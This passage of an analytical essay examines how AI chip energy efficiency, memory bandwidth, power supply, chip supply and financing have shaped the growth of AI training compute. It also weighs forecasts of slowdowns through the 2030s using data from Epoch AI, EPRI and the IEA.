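| A100 | 2020 | about 0.75 | about 0.75 (FP16) |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4 | 2.8 (FP8) |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 | 9.0 (FP4) |
| B300 | 2025 | 2.05 | 12.7 (FP4) |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1.7 | 15.2 (FP4) |

The A100 entry is derived from Epoch AI's comparison with the B200. The H100 and B200 entries for shorter number formats are based on the assumption that speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. Rubin's speeds come from Wccftech, and its rated power of 2,300 watts comes from CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*.

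FP16 efficiency rose 30-fold between the P100 and the B200, or 53% a year, which is close to the MIT estimate. Measured from the V100, one generation later, it rose about 27% a year, because the V100 already had matrix units. That rate is slightly slower than the one for ordinary computers since 2000.

FP16 efficiency has fallen since 2024. The B300 is no faster than the B200 in FP16, but its rated power is 1,100 watts instead of 1,000. Rubin is even less efficient. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* puts its power at about 1,800 to 2,300 watts, and even if the chip could reach its full speed at 1,800 watts, it would only match the B200's efficiency. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, hasn't kept the old trend going either. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's top chip of 2025 was 12% faster than the B300 in FP16, but its rated power was 27% higher.

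This is because designers are giving chip space to shorter number formats. FP8 normally runs twice as fast as FP16, but on Rubin it runs more than four times as fast. The trend in any one format therefore overstates progress while chipmakers are adding hardware for that format, and understates it once they shift to other formats. The FP16 trend now understates progress, as the 64-bit trend did before it.

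Efficiency rose about 200-fold from the P100 to Rubin, or 70% a year, when each chip is measured at its shortest number format. That is faster than the original Koomey's law, but only developers whose models tolerate FP4 get the full benefit. Efficiency at FP8 grew more slowly, from 2.8 trillion FLOP per joule on the H100 to 7.6 trillion on Rubin, or about 28% a year.

Advertised gains also tend to be per chip, and chips keep using more power. Nvidia promised that Rubin would be 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor at training models in FP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Per watt, Rubin is about 1.7 times as fast as the B200.

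### Rated power and the rest of the building

Chips are less efficient in practice than their data sheet figures. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia's top speeds assume a "boost" clock rate, which a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats. They also cite a textbook estimate that thermal design power is about two-thirds of a chip's maximum draw. The overstatement affects the estimated growth rate less, because an error of the same proportion every year cancels out, but the estimate could still be wrong if newer chips fall further short of their ratings than older ones did. The researchers plan to follow up with measurements on real workloads.

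Less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to its AI chips, and cooling takes a good part of the rest, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share at about 40%. At that share, if an operator installs new chips that do the same work with half the energy, and everything else uses as much as before, the building's energy use falls from 100 units to 80. Doubling the chips' efficiency therefore makes the building only 25% more efficient.

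In practice the rest of the building improves too, and hotter chips have pushed operators towards liquid cooling. Still, this may help explain why Pilz and colleagues found slower growth for complete supercomputers than others found for chips. Timing probably also matters, because their data begin in 2019, after Tensor Cores arrived. Since then, chips compared in the same number format have improved at a rate similar to that of the supercomputers.

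### Why memory keeps chips below their peak

All these figures describe how much arithmetic a chip can do if the data is ready when it needs it, but often the data isn't ready. The C870 could perform about 4.5 floating-point operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory, while the B300 can perform about 290 in FP16. Arithmetic has sped up much more than data movement, and engineers call the resulting bottleneck the memory wall.

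The problem is worst when a language model writes an answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. For a single user, the chip uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. An FP16 weight is two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte, though it could do about 290. Its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time, but the chip still uses power to move data and keep the circuits on.

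Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone. With 100 users, it does about 100 operations per byte, roughly a third of its peak. This only helps up to a point, because each conversation also has its own stored data that users can't share, and larger groups usually mean slower answers for each person. The waste is easier to avoid in training, where the model processes a great deal of text at once and the chip can use each weight many times after reading it.

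*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier AI chips concentrated on multiplying one matrix by another, as in training. Generative models rely more on multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers, which reuses data less and needs faster memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) varies widely with the task and the model, and expects a wider range of specialised hardware as a result. Nvidia has designed a version of Rubin with cheaper memory for taking in very long inputs, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less bandwidth.

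If memory bandwidth limits a workload's speed, the relevant trend is bandwidth per watt, which grows 19.4% a year. At that rate, it doubles about every 3.9 years and grows sixfold in ten years, while FP16 speed per watt, at 55.4% a year, grows 82-fold. For such workloads, AI hardware has improved more slowly than the post-slowdown rate of Koomey's law. Lower-precision number formats help here too, since a chip can read four FP4 weights in the time it takes to read one FP16 weight.

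Even the 19.4% includes a jump from 2016, when Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory with the P100. This type of memory has chips stacked on top of each other and placed next to the processor, so data travels millimetres instead of centimetres. The P100 had more than double the memory bandwidth of the best data-centre GPU from Nvidia's previous generation.

Chipmakers seem to have recently put more effort into memory. Nvidia's Rubin can move 22 terabytes a second, nearly three times as much as the company's previous generation, for about twice the power of B300. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. The agent estimate accounts for memory and communication between chips. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither is an efficiency trend, but the difference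 between them means new chips have become more useful for agents than their arithmetic speed alone suggests.

NVIDIA advertises that an eight-chip Rubin server can produce ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the equivalent B200 server, although Rubin is about a quarter less efficient than the B200 in FP16 arithmetic. Buyers care about the tokens, but this is a vendor's result for a single model, Kimi K2 Thinking. A new test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed per megawatt of measured power. It may eventually settle how fast this kind of efficiency is growing, but it is still too new to show a trend.

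### How long the gains can last

Smaller transistors are the main source of lasting improvement. Coroamă and colleagues rank them as the biggest driver of efficiency for every kind of server they studied, ahead of better memory, and expect further gains through 2030. Smaller transistors have become harder to produce, but each new generation can still build on the last. The switch to matrix units, by contrast, can't be repeated once most of a chip's arithmetic runs on them, though designers can still enlarge and refine the units.

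Switching to Tensor Cores raised efficiency roughly fourfold, after allowing for a year and a half of ordinary progress between the P100 and the V100. Switching from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers raised it another eightfold. Together, the two switches multiplied efficiency by about 32, or five doublings. At the slower pace of Koomey's law, five doublings take 13 years. AI chips gained them in less than a decade, on top of ordinary progress.

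Bitcoin mining suggests that ordinary progress could be faster than 30% a year. Mining chips repeat one fixed calculation, so they can't gain efficiency by using shorter numbers. Coroamă and colleagues found that the chips' efficiency still grew 47% a year in the decade to 2024, which they attribute to smaller transistors, specialised designs and better cooling. However, mining needs very little memory, which is where AI chips have made the least progress.

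Premise 1 was therefore wrong about the past decade, at least for developers who could use each new format as it arrived, but it is likely to be closer to the truth in the next one. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, because so many of the gains came from short-term measures such as using shorter numbers and joining several pieces of silicon into one GPU. Epoch AI thinks chipmakers had used up most of the easy gains from shorter numbers by 2025. A few chips can already calculate with numbers shorter than four bits, and Reuther and colleagues list one, IBM's NorthPole, that can use two-bit numbers. But going from four bits to one would make chips at most four times as efficient, and only for models that still work with such crude numbers. That gain would equal about five years of progress at the slower pace.

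## How training compute outgrew chip efficiency

Even when chip efficiency improves slowly, AI developers can increase training compute by using more chips, more power and more time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train the language model GPT-3, released in May 2020. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times as much. Over those five years, energy efficiency would have grown about fourfold at the slower pace of Koomey's law and about tenfold at the original pace.

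Total compute has outgrown energy efficiency for about sixteen years, although the second premise of the hardware argument is that it can't do so for long. Epoch AI found that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. For leading language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year (with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold), or a doubling every 5.2 months.

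### Whether the growth stopped in 2018

In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding acknowledged that the rapid growth in training compute from 2012 to 2018 was a problem for his argument, calling it "a data point in the other direction". But he added that this growth did not appear to have continued after 2018. He also doubted that companies could afford such growth, because the AI company DeepMind's losses had risen from $154 million in 2016 to $572 million in 2018. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also thought that a slowdown "may have already begun".

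Vinding was right that the earlier pace had ended. In 2018, OpenAI researchers had estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months, or growing about elevenfold a year. Training compute has not sustained that rate since. Epoch AI examined models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and found that growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018, with a confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for the American energy research institute EPRI, gives the earlier rate as 6.7-fold a year.

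These estimates leave out two versions of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year. Both versions used so much compute for their time that they make earlier growth look faster and later growth look slower, which may be why the trend seemed to have ended. Growth did also slow, and Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that this was because developers had at first been catching up with existing hardware and then had to build large dedicated clusters.

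Companies also spent far more than DeepMind had lost. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Efficiency, power and time

The compute in a training run is the product of three factors:

training compute (FLOP) = efficiency (FLOP per joule) × power (watts) × training time (seconds)

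The efficiency in this formula is what the whole data centre achieves, which is far below the figure on a chip's data sheet. Nvidia's H100 has a rated efficiency of 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule in FP16. But training runs typically reach only 30% to 40% of their chips' theoretical speed, EPRI estimates, and a large cluster needs about 1,500 watts for each H100, more than twice the chip's own 700. At 35% of full speed, the achieved efficiency is

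1.4 trillion × 0.35 × (700 / 1,500) ≈ 0.23 trillion FLOP per joule

or about a sixth of the rated figure. xAI trained Grok 3, the predecessor of Grok 4, on about 100,000 of these chips in a data centre with a capacity of 150 megawatts, for perhaps 120 days. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to EPRI's estimate of 4 × 10^26. The agreement is partly built in, because researchers often estimate a model's training compute from its hardware and training time.

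Training compute is the product of power, training time and energy efficiency, so its growth is the product of their growth. Grok 3 used about 20 times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out two years earlier. Its cluster had 6.8 times the power, and its training lasted about a quarter longer. Dividing 20 by these two increases leaves a factor of about 2.3 for efficiency. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on Nvidia's A100 chips, and Grok 3's H100s have about 1.8 times the A100's rated efficiency, so better chips can account for most of that factor.

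The same division works for the long-term trend. Leading chips have become about 1.4 times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has also grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. For compute to grow fivefold a year, power must therefore grow about 2.55-fold a year. Each factor's share in the table is based on its logarithm, so the shares add up to 100% even though the factors multiply.

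| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | 1.4× | 21% |
| Power | 2.55× | 58% |
| Training time | 1.4× | 21% |
| Training compute | 5× | 100% |

Chip efficiency thus supplied about a fifth of the growth in training compute. The share would be 18% if efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues measured for whole AI supercomputers.

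The power figure in the table comes from dividing growth in training compute by the other two factors. Direct estimates are somewhat lower. EPRI found that power grew 2.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2025. At that rate the three factors multiply to 4.3, which is still within the confidence interval for compute growth. Developers may also have learned to keep their chips busier. Epoch AI found that the share of theoretical speed that training runs achieve rose about 1.1-fold a year, but it had data for only 22 models. Measures of training compute also count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so switching to shorter numbers raises the measured total even though each operation is less precise.

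Most of the extra power went to extra chips. In the largest training runs since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, while each chip's speed grew 1.41-fold, according to Epoch AI. Growth at recent data centres divides between power and efficiency in much the same way. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (Epoch AI), and the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (Epoch AI). These rates equal about 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites grew about 1.4-fold a year. Nearly all these estimates rely on Epoch AI's own databases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if separate groups had collected the data.

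### What slower efficiency gains cost in time

The original and slower paces of Koomey's law, 1.56-fold and 1.31-fold a year, differ by a factor of about 1.19 a year, which compounds to

1.19^5 ≈ 2.4

over five years. Suppose AI chips fall to the slower pace while power and training time keep growing as before. After five years, a developer's largest training run has less than half the compute it would have had at the original pace. If compute is growing fivefold a year, making up a factor of 2.4 takes

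ln 2.4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.54 years

or about six and a half months.

If efficiency were the only source of growth, with power and training time fixed, it would take 8.3 years at the slower pace to reach the level of training compute that the original pace would have delivered in five, a delay of more than three years. Because developers keep adding power and training time, the same slowdown in Koomey's law causes a delay of only half a year.

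The half-year gap keeps widening by about 40 days for every year the slower pace lasts, so after ten years at that pace it is more than a year.

The calculation assumes that slower efficiency gains don't affect how fast developers add power. That is reasonable for a developer already using all the electricity it can get, which loses the full factor of 2.4. A developer that can get more electricity could keep its compute growing at the old rate by using 2.4 times the power. The extra electricity would cost much less than the hardware. xAI's Colossus data centre had about $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. If electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, running Colossus at full power for four years costs about $740 million. Using 2.4 times the power adds about $1 billion, or 13% of the combined cost of hardware and electricity.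 A developer with a fixed budget could buy about 12% less compute, a delay of only four weeks.

That estimate leaves out the larger buildings, cooling systems and grid connections that the extra power requires. Ostrovsky notes that energy is cheap compared with hardware, but that a shortage of grid connections has held AI companies back. A realistic delay after five years is therefore between one month and half a year, unless the higher costs also discourage investors.

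EPRI gives another reason not to treat the factors as independent. Where power is scarce, developers might use a jump in efficiency to train larger models instead of saving electricity, so losing that jump would reduce compute. But compute has grown at a steady rate through many industry changes. This may be because larger training runs also need more data and preliminary experiments, which take time to prepare. If so, developers might not have been able to use all the extra efficiency that the original pace would have given them.

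### Limits on power and limits on money

Energy efficiency determines how much computing speed a developer gets from each megawatt. Price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, determines how much it gets from its budget. The developer's total speed can't exceed the smaller of two amounts:

power × speed per watt

hardware budget × speed per dollar

Colossus has about $35,000 of hardware per chip and uses about 1,500 watts per chip. At those rates, a company with $3.5 billion could buy 100,000 chips, which would need 150 megawatts. If its site can supply only 100 megawatts, it can run about 67,000 of them. More efficient chips would then let it train a larger model, but cheaper chips would only save money. If the site can supply 300 megawatts, the budget is the limit, and the company needs cheaper chips to train a larger model.

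Only the tighter limit determines how much compute the company gets, so slowdowns in efficiency and price-performance don't multiply. If each falls behind by a factor of 2.4, the company ends up with 2.4 times less compute, not 5.8 times less.

Price-performance has recently improved faster than energy efficiency. Epoch AI divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusting for inflation and differences in number format. Speed per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (confidence interval 36% to 66%). It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200. Because the period includes just one such switch, it is weak evidence of the long-term rate. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was 35% a year.

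Chip prices can also change when the chips themselves don't. The H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so a dollar bought about 15% more speed even though the chip used just as much power. Google gets about 2.5 times as much computing speed per dollar from its TPU v6e as Nvidia's customers get from the Blackwell GB300. This is partly because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's large profit margin. If competition reduced that margin, AI companies could buy more compute with the same money, even if energy efficiency stopped improving.

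Better price-performance accounts for only a small part of the growth in training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, training costs have to grow about 3.4-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5-fold.

### Why one training run can't keep growing fivefold

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If the computing power sold keeps growing at a steady rate, the world's total stock of AI compute will eventually grow at the same rate. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

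The largest training runs have been growing about twice as fast as the supply of compute. Developers can keep this up only by making runs longer or giving them a larger share of the available chips.

Longer runs eventually stop being worthwhile, because a competitor that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date and has to choose its hardware and methods when training begins. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of g each year, a run lasting L years achieves effective compute proportional to

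L / g^L

which is highest when L = 1 / ln g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, so g is about 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, the leading runs will reach that length around May 2027, although the confidence interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

If training time stops growing and nothing else changes, training compute grows about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. That is a loss of a factor of 1.4 a year, compared with 1.19 for the slowdown in Koomey's law. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that training runs can outgrow the total chip supply only by taking a larger share of it.

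That fraction was still small in early 2025. EPRI estimates that the world had AI chips equivalent to about 4 million H100s in mid-2024, and the total was doubling roughly every ten months. Colossus, with 200,000 chips in February 2025, had about 3% of the world's supply. If the compute for a training run of fixed length grows fivefold a year while the chip supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. Starting from 3%, it would need nearly all the world's AI chips after five years.

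A single company would run out sooner. A chart in Ostrovsky's overview shows that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of the compute spent on research and development. The rest went to experiments and to models that the companies never released. If a company gives a fifth of its research compute to the final run, it can double that share each year for little more than two years before nothing remains for experiments. It could also buy chips that would otherwise go to someone else, though not every company can increase its share of the world's chips at once. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the world's supply.

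When training runs can't get longer or use a larger share of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as supply. If supply still grows 2.5-fold a year, making up the factor of 2.4 lost to slower efficiency gains would take nearly a year instead of half a year.

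## How long more power, chips and money can make up the difference

Developers have so far made up for slow efficiency gains with more electricity, chips, memory and money, which contradicts the second premise of the hardware argument. But they now need so much power and hardware that they are straining electricity grids, memory makers and the budgets of some of the world's richest firms.

The recent growth of training runs can hardly last beyond the mid-2030s. If the power of the largest run keeps growing 2.2-fold a year from Grok 3's 150 megawatts in early 2025, a single run in 2035 will need

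0.15 gigawatts × 2.2^10 ≈ 400 gigawatts

where a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. The world used about 28,600 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). That is an average of about 3,300 gigawatts, so one training run would take an eighth of it.

### If power stopped growing

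Suppose developers can get no more power and can't make their training runs any longer. Training compute then grows only as fast as energy efficiency. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, a hundredfold increase takes

ln 100 / ln g

years. That is about 17 years at the slower pace of Koomey's law, about 10 at the original pace, and under 3 at the recent fivefold growth. For comparison, GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out less than three years later.

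The table adds two cases in which power keeps growing. In the first, it grows about 25% a year, the rate implied by the IEA's projection for AI-focused data centres to 2030. In the second, it grows 2.2-fold a year, which is EPRI's figure for training runs.

| Growth in power | Time to 100× compute, slower pace | Time to 100× compute, original pace | Delay from the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 years | 10 years | 7 years |
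| 25% a year | 9.5 years | 7 years | 2.5 years |
| 2.2-fold a year | 4.4 years | 3.7 years | 7 months |

The slowdown in Koomey's law therefore matters most if power stops growing. Compute would still grow exponentially, perhaps somewhat faster than the slower pace of Koomey's law suggests. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has recently improved by about 40% a year, and at that rate compute would grow a hundredfold in about 14 years. An operator with a fixed power supply would have to keep spending money on new chips, because it benefits from better efficiency only when it replaces old ones.

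### How fast power is growing

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has been doubling every ten months. In November 2026, the largest was Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its IT power, which covers computing hardware but not cooling, at about 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

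The largest planned site on the same list, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3,600 megawatts by then. Present plans imply a doubling time of about 16 months. Epoch AI counts only sites where construction has begun, so a company could still start a bigger one. There is just about enough time to build it, since the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to their first gigawatt.

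Training runs may come to need more power than a single site can supply. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, partly because they expect training time to grow only 10% to 20% a year from now on, so more of the growth in computation must come from using more power. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their own data to June 2030 and got 9 gigawatts, 2 million chips and a cost of $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Neither forecast depends on whether anyone can supply that much power. The largest American power plant generates about 7 gigawatts, so a developer would probably have to connect several data centres. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

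Companies' total power has grown faster than the power of single sites. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2027, compared with threefold a year before.

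The IEA expects much slower growth for the world as a whole. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centres together will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and that consumption at AI-focused data centres will triple. In November 2026 the agency still warned that the total could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, tripling power over five years would let AI compute grow about 1.75-fold a year. That is slower than in 2025, when the world's stock of AI compute tripled, by Epoch AI's estimate.

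These forecasts are hard to reconcile. The IEA's 950 terawatt-hours is an average of 108 gigawatts for all the world's data centres combined, including those not used for AI. Epoch AI and EPRI consider more than 100 gigawatts of capacity plausible for AI alone, and Ostrovsky puts American AI data centres at 100 gigawatts if the trend continues. Some of the gap exists because data centres don't always run at full capacity. Most of the rest exists because the IEA allows for shortages of equipment and grid connections, while the higher figures largely extend past growth. The IEA's forecast for 2025 was about right, but electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% that year, twice the average rate the agency now expects. It thinks growth could be higher after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

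### Why cheap electricity can still cause delays

At newer sites, as at Colossus, electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana will have about 2,064 megawatts of IT power at the end of 2029 and cost $78.2 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026), or about $38 billion per gigawatt. With cooling, a gigawatt of computing hardware at a site like this draws perhaps 1.2 gigawatts. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs

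1.2 million kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.07 ≈ $740 million

a year. Over five years of use, electricity comes to $3.7 billion, or about 9% of the total. The share is nearer 7% if a gigawatt costs $50 billion, the upper estimate that The Information attributes to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Doubling the price of electricity would make compute less than 10% more expensive.

A missing grid connection costs far more. Spread over five years, $38 billion is $7.6 billion a year, so a finished one-gigawatt data center that sits idle for a year wastes about ten times what its electricity would have cost. If a year of computing is worth at least what it normally costs, the owner would do better to pay almost 80 cents per kilowatt-hour than to wait. A sensible company wastes less money by ordering chips to arrive when the power does, but its compute still grows more slowly.

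Paying more doesn't always shorten the wait. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023, according to the magazine Works in Progress, because grid operators have to study each project's effect on the network and have a large backlog. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes utilities that agree to supply a data centre with, say, 500 megawatts in 2027 and later postpone it to 2029, because they can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers any sooner. In a scenario with high data centre demand, Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) found that such obstacles keep most of the necessary new power plants from opening by 2030, so existing gas and coal plants run more.

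How much construction delays slow AI depends on whether they keep getting longer. If every project takes two years longer than before, compute reaches each level two years late but still grows at the same rate. Growth slows only if each new round of construction takes longer than the last.

### Chips and memory

Like power, high-bandwidth memory is in short supply, and nearly every leading AI chip needs it. The IEA reported in spring 2026 that the memory shortage had developed within six months, and expected it to last at least through the end of 2027. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributed largely to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

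Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory stacks into one unit, has also limited supply. In a 2025 discussion of Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a commenter estimated that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, used only 5% to 10% of its most advanced production lines for them. AI companies were taking up the spare capacity as fast as the supply of packaging and memory allowed. This evidence is rough, but it suggests why chip supply could grow so quickly without many new factories. Growth would have to slow once AI had taken whatever capacity other customers could spare.

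The shortages haven't yet stopped the growth. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the amount it shipped in the second. Epoch AI found that the number of chips rose about 65% and that the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips.

Making chips more efficient saves electricity, but it doesn't supply the parts needed to make more of them. So while memory or packaging is the tightest limit, Koomey's law has little effect on how much compute the world gets.

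### Who pays for the expansion

The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expected this to rise by another 75% in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, estimates that the biggest American companies will spend $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2% of the country's economic output, and that companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres.

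In June 2026, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The companies would then be unable to pay for it from their earnings alone. The IEA concluded that further growth depends on capital markets, and therefore on how much investors expect AI to earn.

Investors have been willing to lend for AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. About $35 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Broadcom has promised to cover much of the loss on most of that $35 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest part of the protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5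 billion without protection. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic's case is weaker evidence about what would happen in a general downturn, when suppliers like Broadcom might be less able to make such promises.

### Whether compute growth slows after 2028

Nesov, a writer on LessWrong, argued in 2025 that growth in computing power will slow sharply at the end of the decade because spending can't keep rising. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips. Nesov expected the company's site in Abilene, Texas, to be about 160 times as fast as that system in 2026, an increase of 3.55-fold a year. The cost of such systems was rising 2.35-fold a year, which would take it from about $25 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible, but thought nobody would spend $770 billion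 unless AI had become far more capable.

If spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov took to be 1.4-fold a year. On these assumptions, the speed of the largest training system grows about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050. One commenter expected chip production to keep growing somewhat and put the later growth rate at 1.56-fold a year, which brings the date forward to about 2045. Another noted that Nvidia could cut its large profit margins. Nesov answered that eliminating them would be a one-time gain, saving less than three years.

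Nesov has been partly right so far. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Abilene would have the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in November, close to Nesov's 1.1 million. But Nesov's system for 2028 would need about 15 million, and the largest single site in Epoch AI's projections for the start of that year has 3.7 million. Even Hyperion will have only 5.2 million at the end of 2029. Unless a developer trains on several of these sites at once, growth will fall behind Nesov's trend before spending levels off.

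Lead times, the gaps between deciding to expand and having a working system, are another reason to expect a slowdown. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated lead times for different levels of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
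| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the time a project takes. Investors prefer to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so longer projects mean slower growth. By this estimate, a developer on OpenAI's path would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2035 instead of 2030, so the value of its compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. The size of the effect is uncertain, because xAI finished Colossus in 122 days when a project of that scale usually took about two years.

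Epoch AI's study of the leading companies' share of compute points to a similar date for different reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if worldwide investment more than doubled each year. Even if investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of the world's current economic output.

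Others think companies will get the power they need at a price they can afford. Ostrovsky argues that companies prepared to pay for chips can probably pay for electricity too, and points out that American electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, have been roughly flat since the early 2000s. Levitt and Giuffre, analysts at S&P Global, also expect data centres to find power despite the grid's limits, with suppliers that can deliver it quickly earning a premium.

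Many developers already generate their own power, a trend that *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes in detail. Gas turbines helped xAI open Colossus quickly, and Meta is paying for ten gas-fired plants for Hyperion, according to The Next Web. But worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. The IEA calculates that an operator relying on its own turbines has to install 30% to 70% more capacity than it needs, to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas at data centres by 2030, but only about a fifth of the American projects it tracks have begun clearing land or building.

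A cheaper source of power is the capacity that grids keep for a few hours of peak demand. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down during those hours, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%. Operators would have to pause expensive chips, but only briefly. Ostrovsky acknowledges that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

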